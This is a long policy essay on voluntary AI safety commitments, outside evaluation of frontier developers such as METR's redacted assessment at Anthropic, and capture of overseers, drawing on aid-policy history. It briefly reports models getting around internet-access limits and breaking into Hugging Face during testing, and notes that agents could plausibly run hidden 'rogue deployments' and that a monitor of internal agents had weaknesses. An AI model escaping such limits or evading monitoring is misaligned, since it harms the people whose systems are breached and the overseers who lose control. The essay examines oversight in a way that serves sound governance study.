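The promises have become easier to check since 2023, but the penalties threatened for breaking them have not become stronger. Even the two-stage timetable of December 2026 lacks the rewards that made stages useful in the Philippines, where the client received something it wanted for each step it took. A company gains nothing by hiring its auditor on time and loses nothing by being late, except perhaps some goodwill.

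Governments could release some of their support in stages. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that no private company can replicate. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a chemical weapon has reason to value that help. But refusing it to a company that broke its promises would make the model more dangerous, so officials would face the Samaritan's dilemma. Contracts are easier to withhold, as the Pentagon showed, though for a different purpose.

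### Prototypes or substitutes for law

Supporters of voluntary promises can reasonably answer that this is the wrong standard, since nobody designed the promises to work like aid conditions. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments were a good first step, because they came faster than legislation and let policymakers see prototype rules in use. A voluntary scheme also lets companies try different methods before a legislature requires one of them for everybody. OpenAI's blueprint describes the White House commitments as one of the existing building blocks of a national safety framework.

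This argument has one good example, safety frameworks. They began as a company's own idea in 2023, became a promise to governments at Seoul in 2024, and then became a legal duty for large developers under California's Senate Bill 53. The California legislature could require companies to publish and follow a framework partly because working frameworks already existed.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but warned that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, were more modest and called it a start.

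Critics mainly complain that promises don't change developers' incentives. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the danger, because the harm from their decisions falls on the public. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that there would eventually have to be "external assessments with teeth". Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

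A different complaint is that large companies gain from helping to negotiate these agreements. In July 2023 the political economist Victor Menaldo told Michigan Public (2023) that established firms can shape such agreements to suit themselves while newcomers have no say. The worry persisted. After the White House met leading developers in August 2026 about rules for frontier models, smaller labs objected that the government was keeping its rulebook private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Keeping the rules private also prevents outsiders from checking whether developers follow them.

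Much of this disagreement depends on what would have happened without the promises. If a federal law had been close in September 2026, the accord may have helped the companies avoid it. That seems unlikely, since the president opposed a law and Congress was stuck, and a weak promise is probably better than nothing. But a signing ceremony can also make inaction easier. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and presented that as already achieved. If other officials agree, they will see less need for a law, and the threat of legislation that was supposed to back the accord will weaken further.

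A prototype is also useful only if somebody records where it fails, and the government did not do this after 2023. Wang and colleagues did it from outside government, using only public documents, and published their results more than two years after the first companies signed. The December deadlines make this much easier. Early in February 2027 the White House could, without a new law, publish a list showing which of the six companies had hired an auditor, adopted standards and held a board meeting. The list would give the companies their first reason to think that someone was checking.

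## Checking a partner that controls what you can see

Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord must hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The company still decides which systems and records the auditor may see, so it can meet the deadline with an auditor who learns very little. A patron has the same problem with every condition it places on its support. If q, the chance in the decision rule that the patron notices a breach, is close to zero, the client can ignore even a huge penalty that the patron fully intends to impose.

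### Hamlets on paper

In 1962 Diem's government in South Vietnam began moving peasants on a large scale into "strategic hamlets", fortified villages meant to cut the guerrillas off from food and recruits. Diem's brother, Ngo Dinh Nhu, ran the programme and wanted quick results, and the province chiefs told him what he wanted to hear. By autumn the government was reporting more than 3,200 finished hamlets holding about a third of the population. American officials relied heavily on such figures to judge how the war was going.

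Diem's generals killed him in November 1963, and the figures lost his backing. The next month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara visited Saigon and wrote to President Johnson that conditions in the countryside had probably been deteriorating since July. He wrote that Washington had not realised how badly because of its "undue dependence on distorted Vietnamese reporting". The United States had thousands of advisers in the country, and some had sent pessimistic reports, but the American command in Saigon had preferred the official numbers.

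If Washington had tied its aid to the number of hamlets, the condition would have been specific and easy to measure. But Diem could have met it on paper, because his own officials did the counting.

### What control over the check does to q

An AI developer can write favourable reports about itself, and it usually also sets the terms of outside evaluations. Evaluators need data, logs and access to models, all of which the developer holds. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

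For the patron to notice a breach, four things have to go right. The evaluator must have access to the system where the problem is, enough time to find it, and permission to look for that kind of problem. Then the finding has to reach somebody who can punish the developer. If each of these has an independent 0.7 chance of going right, the chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

In the earlier example of a government that could withdraw a $1 billion contract, q was 0.8 and r was 0.4, so the developer's expected loss from a breach was $320 million. With q at 0.24, the expected loss falls to $96 million. That is less than the $100 million cost of the tests themselves, so the developer would skip them even if it had no rivals. Multiplying the four chances also assumes that they are independent. In practice the developer influences all four, and if it has something to hide, it has reason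 to lower them all at once.

### How an outside evaluation works

METR's record shows how much its evaluations depend on developers' cooperation. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports on its website, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and it produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can also test a closed model without the developer's help, but only after its public release.

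| | Test without the developer | Partnership around a release | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The evaluator | Usually the developer | The developer invites the evaluator in |
| What the evaluator sees | The public product or downloadable weights | Usually the model through an outside interface, sometimes with extra information | Internal data, documents and staff |
| What it may publish | Whatever it finds | Whatever a private contract allows | Its conclusions, minus what the developer redacts |

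In a typical partnership, the developer contacts an evaluator shortly before releasing a model and offers access and free tokens (units of model use). The evaluator runs its tests and sends back the results. The developer may summarise them in the model's system card, a document describing how it tested the model, and the evaluator may publish its own report. The developer then decides whether to release the model, and the evaluator can't stop it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders rarely see the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

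Such a test can also be too narrow to catch the danger. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would. That approach reveals little about AI agents working inside a developer's own network. The incident that did most to expose this gap happened during internal testing, when OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of the finished product could easily have missed this, since it happened before any customer had the models.

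The proposed answer is an embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company, often in its offices, with access much like an employee's. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR carried out the first one in March 2026. Early results suggest that evaluators with deeper access find more serious problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study published that spring, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human's knowledge.

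### Who does the testing

AI developers do most of the publicly reported checking of their models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping exercise, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, developers had run 68 per cent, or about 350, on their own models.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes mostly from a small set of charities, companies and governments. The researchers found this pattern significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. Their map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss undeclared funding and outside tests that system cards omit.

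Few people have the skills to evaluate AI systems, so a small group of evaluators isn't necessarily bad. But if a developer dislikes an evaluator's report, it can do without the evaluator more easily than the evaluator can do without it. That dependence is one way evaluators can be captured.

### What developers do with the findings

Checking helps a patron only if somebody acts on what the checkers find. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for evidence of such action. They collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and drew 1,120 separate findings from them.

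Many of these findings called for no response, so the researchers narrowed the list. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. For the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response from the company. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent.

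Governments did little better. There was documented evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

A company may have fixed a problem without documenting its response to the finding, perhaps because an announcement would have told attackers where to look, or because it was already working on the fix and saw no reason to credit an outsider. Since the count requires explicit credit, the true share of ignored findings must be lower than 86 per cent if any company made a fix without mentioning the evaluator. Nobody outside the companies can say how much lower. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, then 77 findings, or 43 per cent of the significant ones, would still have gone unanswered.

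The study may also err in the opposite direction. It could only include published reports, so it missed any finding that a developer kept private. A documented response may also be weaker than it looks. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

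The missing documents matter to a patron almost as much as missing fixes would. A government can't tell from the public record which developers act on bad news, so it doesn't know which to reward and which to penalise.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most developers have. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six employees equipment and office space, but kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

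By then METR had also spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models might advance faster than its safety work, and because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for such acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question. They interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

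METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

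#### The evidence readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The most important measurement left for the public was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of that index, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A sceptical reader could conclude from these numbers that not much had changed. METR's staff disagreed, partly because of information they could not publish, and they acknowledged that the public has to rely on their judgement more than would be ideal.

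Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and might help its rivals move faster. This reason deserves some weight, since rivals would want details of what speeds up AI research, and people who fear a race between developers should not want them published either. But a developer could give the same reason for removing material that was merely embarrassing, and a reader cannot tell which kind Anthropic removed. Even the full text might not settle the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

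METR's published terms offer some protection. The company may redact material, but METR may disclose that it did so and say whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR used this right and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the benchmark index was the whole case.

The company also influenced the scope. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Safety advocates often ask what share of its computing power a developer devotes to safety, and the public still doesn't know Anthropic's share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal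 systems or unreleased models.

#### What the access achieved

The assessment still gave the public information that Anthropic had not. In its public risk report for August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had not lied, but people who read only the public version would have been more reassured than the private one justified.

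METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in May, writing that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because the company relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

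On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's work influenced the filing, though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and also had legal risks to consider.

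### What a stronger check would need

Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to be audited more like accountants audit companies. Their proposal has more than forty co-authors, including several from METR and other evaluators that would get more work if developers adopted it. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

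They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much trust an audit deserves. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and matches current best practice. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important, which would bring q close to 1.

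The METR assessment goes beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but it falls short of the proposal in several places.

| What Brundage and colleagues ask for | What happened at Anthropic in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access to private information, including how the company allocates computing power | METR saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic dropped the check on safety's share of computing power |
| Auditors who can adjust the scope as issues emerge | Anthropic could narrow the scope partway through |
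| No commercial influence, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and company | METR took no payment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work |
| Full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, with redacted versions for the public | METR published a redacted version and listed what was missing |

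The last row offers the most practical way round the secrecy problem. Anthropic says its redactions protect information useful to rivals. That is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report.

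Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An audit is of little use once the developer has changed the model, so each conclusion should come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them fails. They accept that none of this works without standards to audit against and strong incentives to meet them. Auditors who know enough about frontier AI are also scarce.

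#### The industry's position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them. It says assessors can confirm the company's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning, study the same question with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biology.

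Its practical points are sound. Internal teams know their systems best, few outside organisations are qualified, and no agreed technical standards exist, so two assessors' results may not be comparable. Repeating a company's tests is expensive, and a model may give different answers to the same question. Brundage and colleagues would accept most of this and conclude that the world needs more auditors and better standards.

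The real disagreement is over who decides when to call the assessors in. Under the forum's approach, developers engage them "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The forum suggests that repeating a test is helpful when a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold. But an outside check could also hurt the developer most at that point, because a different result might delay the release. A developer under the pressure Holden Karnofsky described, to declare that systems lack dangerous capabilities, would be deciding whether to invite someone who might contradict it.

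#### Access that the developer can take back

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on that last point, since a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions. Since September, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, and Anthropic let it do so, which partly answers the criticism. Still, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

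Voluntary access also creates a problem for the patron, because a developer that lets evaluators in will have more published faults than one that keeps them out. If a government punishes the faults it reads about, it raises r for the open developer but not for the closed one. Other developers would learn to refuse access, and q would fall across the industry. A government could avoid this by penalising refusal more heavily than the faults that access reveals, but it would need the power to demand access from every developer.

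## How the backer is captured

A patron with good information and the power to punish may still do nothing, either because it needs something from the client badly enough to keep quiet or because it has come to see the client's interests as its own. In the decision rule q × r × L > c, capture mostly lowers r, the chance that the patron acts on a breach it has noticed. It can also lower q, the chance that the patron notices a breach, if the patron stops looking.

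### What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulators. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A state can keep out new rivals or fix prices, which companies find hard to do for themselves. An industry will often prefer these favours to cash, because a subsidy would attract new companies that would take a share of it.

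One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, limits were looser where railway journeys were long and trucks were less of a threat. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but the idea is now associated with his name.

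Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler's followers find out who gains from a rule and conclude that the winners arranged it. By that reasoning, any developer that gained from a safety law would have captured the legislature. They reserve the word for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

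- set out a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted with that aim, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Capture is weak if the regulation still does more good than having none, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Stigler worried about industries that acquire rules for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it, and this is the more likely danger with AI developers.

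The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed can be used to measure it, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety. Funders and evaluators are easier to judge because they publish their aims, and an outsider can compare their later conduct with those aims.

| | Did the patron move away from its own goal? | Did the client set out to cause the move? |
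|---|---|---|
| Honest persuasion | No. Good evidence changed its view of how to reach the goal | Yes |
| Shared belief | Perhaps, if the belief is wrong | No. Each side reached the belief separately |
| Capture | Yes | Yes |

Shared belief is easy to confuse with what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the firms set out to produce it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a broadly similar charge against AI companies and safety organisations together. They argue that in older fields such as nuclear power, engineers measured the risk and democratic institutions decided how much of it to accept, but that AI companies and safety groups have taken over both jobs and loosened the meaning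 of terms such as "red-teaming".

Critics have a point about who decides, since developers write their own thresholds. But before they had any dealings with frontier developers, many safety advocates already feared that AI could cause human extinction. If that fear distorts their judgement, they are mistaken rather than captured, because the developers didn't cause it.

A client can influence its patron through money, the movement of staff between the two, and the patron's fear of losing access, dependence on the client's information, and stake in the client's success.

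### Fear of losing access

From 1985 an American law, the Pressler Amendment, allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Pakistan was then the main route for American weapons to the rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Presidents Reagan and Bush signed the certificate every year through 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to sign and the aid stopped. Pakistan's programme had also advanced by then, which may partly explain his decision.

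The main purpose of one early grant in AI was access. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with this larger proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

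The announcement discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication. The money was for general support, and the announcement lists no reform that OpenAI had to make to keep it, so in the terms used for wartime aid, it was an inducement.

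In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the foundation's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained validation as a safety venture. If he was right, the foundation had lent OpenAI its reputation and would have found it awkward to criticise OpenAI afterwards.

The foundation also wrote that it would judge the grant by whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk. During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. To call this capture, a critic would need to show that Karnofsky thought the change was harmful and kept quiet to protect the relationship. Defenders of the grant say that he pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety,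 and that without the money OpenAI would have raised funds elsewhere sooner.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, so if OpenAI had hoped for friendly oversight, it did not get it from her.

### Dependence on the client's information

Washington judged the war in South Vietnam partly by the hamlet figures that Diem's officials supplied. OpenAI's non-profit board had a similar problem. It legally controlled the whole company but learned what was happening inside it largely from Sam Altman and his staff. Toner testified in 2026 that the board found out about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Another former director, Natasha McCauley, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was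 telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Fortune 2023 describes the sequence). Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them owned shares, and a pending sale would have let them sell some at a valuation of about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter calling for Altman's return. According to Fortune (2026), he later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

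Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Courthouse News reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, exchanged texts about who should join it. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

The evidence meets two of Carpenter and Moss's requirements fairly well. Control of the board moved towards people Altman and his backers could accept, and pressure from Altman's side helped cause this. Whether the change took OpenAI away from its mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit remains in dispute. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the dismissal arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product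 safety or the pace of development.

That finding helps Altman less than it seems to, because a board that can't trust its chief executive can't be sure about safety either. Outsiders also can't judge the finding, because the new board commissioned the review of its own chief executive and published only a summary. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two of its safety teams. Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of them, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. She and the former directors gave their evidence for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman. Musk said he would appeal.

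The old directors resisted and lost their seats, so they don't fit the usual picture of captured overseers. The lesson for their successors is that using the board's main power could wreck the organisation it governs. A director who believes this has a low r, regardless of what the charter permits.

Governments also depend on developers for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance of AI turn to the dominant companies, which have their own interests in the outcome. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one version of this concern, that companies swamp regulators with technical material. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence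 than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law.

So the industry doesn't seem to capture its regulators through public comments alone. But the researchers counted citations and did not measure whose comments changed a rule. They also couldn't study private meetings or the companies' unpublished test results, where developers have the greatest advantage.

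### Money

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw some US troops from South Korea. South Korea responded with a secret campaign to win over members of the US Congress. The businessman Tongsun Park handed out cash and gifts, which he paid for with commissions on American rice sold to South Korea. American aid credit financed some of those sales, so the patron's own aid was helping to pay for the lobbying. The scandal broke in 1976, and one former congressman went to prison.

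Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, would call this corruption, and reserves the word "capture" for regulators who have not been bribed or threatened. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers both kinds of case. Legal payments matter more with AI, and one of the best-documented cases involves an evaluator.

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 of the problems and had the answers to most of them, but Epoch's contract barred it from saying so. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on the test. No earlier model had passed 2 per cent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted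 in January 2025 that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was keeping back a set of answers so it could check for itself.

A clause in its client's contract caused Epoch's silence, which worked against its purpose of informing the public about AI. For that one decision, the evidence comes close to meeting all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. But they also require the pattern to repeat, and Epoch's next big decision went against OpenAI's interests. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released publicly and published a score of about 10 per cent. The gap between that score and OpenAI's own had innocent explanations, including a different version of the model, less computing power and a different selection of problems, but the result still embarrassed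 OpenAI.

Developers and their leaders also spend money on politics. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the campaign group Public Citizen's finding that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised for the 2026 elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave personally. It wants a single set of national rules to replace differing state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's frontier AI safety law. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

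Intent is usually the hardest thing to prove, but here the donors say what they want. It is harder to show what effect their donations have. President Trump already opposed limits on AI development, so a lenient federal policy after the elections would not prove that the donations caused it. Money spent in favour of regulation can capture a legislator too. A legislator who owes a seat to Anthropic's donation may hesitate to support a rule that Anthropic dislikes, even if they agree about most others.

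### A stake in the client's success

One American adviser in Iraq told Chinchilla that advisers felt pressure to send overly rosy reports about their Iraqi units, because Washington wanted to withdraw. The United States had made its exit depend on the Iraqi army's success, so reports of the army's problems reflected badly on American policy. This isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because the pressure came from the American side, not from the Iraqi client.

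The clearest parallel in AI is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that much of the foundation's roughly $130 billion in wealth is a 26 per cent stake in the company. If the foundation halts a model for safety reasons, it may reduce its own wealth and the grants it can make.

Several people who pay for AI safety work hold, or have held, shares in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the field's main donors, led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Press reports say Moskovitz moved a stake worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025 so he would not profit personally. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and many of Anthropic's employees also plan to donate shares. Some of that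 money will probably go to organisations whose job includes criticising Anthropic.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. A donor who owned 0.1 per cent of the company would then have held $1.75 billion in shares. If a strict safety law cut the share price by 5 per cent, that donor would lose $87.5 million, more than most AI safety organisations spend in a year. The donor may still support the law, but a charity that depends on the donor has reason to wonder whether they do, and may soften its criticism of Anthropic without being asked.

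None of this shows that Anthropic sold shares to these people to influence them, or that the shares changed their views. Carpenter and Moss warn against reasoning from motive alone. The listing makes these holdings easier to judge, because listed shares are easier to sell than private ones. Once any restrictions on sales by early investors expire, a safety funder that keeps a large holding will be choosing to keep it.

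### Movement of staff

In 2022 the Washington Post reported that at least fifteen retired American generals and admirals had worked as paid consultants to Saudi Arabia's defence ministry since 2016, while the kingdom fought in Yemen with American weapons. A serving officer who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the client. Working closely with a client can have the same effect without a job offer. Chinchilla notes that advisers who live with a foreign unit for months sometimes "go native", identifying with their hosts even when the hosts' aims conflict with their own government's.

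AI developers hire people from government and philanthropy, and governments appoint technology executives as advisers. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister in 2023, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. He said he would give the pay to charity, and the terms barred him from lobbying for the companies for a time. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in early 2025, after working as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security put Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia on a board that advised it on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, alongside academics and civil rights leaders. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned senior executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels to advise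 it on technology.

These appointments show that capture was possible, but an investigator would need to find a decision they changed to show that it happened. The direction of the move also matters. A regulator who joins a company may have favoured it beforehand in the hope of a job, whereas a company researcher who joins a regulator brings knowledge along with old loyalties. Christiano, whom the US AI Safety Institute hired in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety, had worked at OpenAI and founded the organisation that became METR, and few people without such experience could have done the job.

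### What insiders gain

Close relationships are often worth their drawbacks, because an outsider may not know enough to be useful. Chinchilla interviewed 28 American military advisers who had served in conflicts from Vietnam to Afghanistan. One who had served in El Salvador thought that his presence had restrained the unit he advised, even if his advice achieved nothing. Another served with a militia unit in northern Mali in 2011, where his team found that Al-Qaeda's local branch was stronger than the American embassy believed. The embassy, far from the area, mostly discounted his reports and misjudged the situation.

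The best evidence from AI comes from insiders who used their position against the client's wishes. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman after seeing his conduct at close range. METR, working inside Anthropic, published a higher estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research than Anthropic's public report had suggested. In May 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that the company had threatened, in its exit agreements, to take back shares from leavers who criticised it, and OpenAI dropped the threat. These cases show that access doesn't always silence people, but they can't show how often it does, because insiders who stay quiet leave no record.

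Developers have also backed laws that bind them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, which much of the industry wanted, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic then endorsed California's Senate Bill 53. That October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This is Stigler's argument that established firms welcome rules newcomers can't afford to follow, but it fits Senate Bill 53 badly because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

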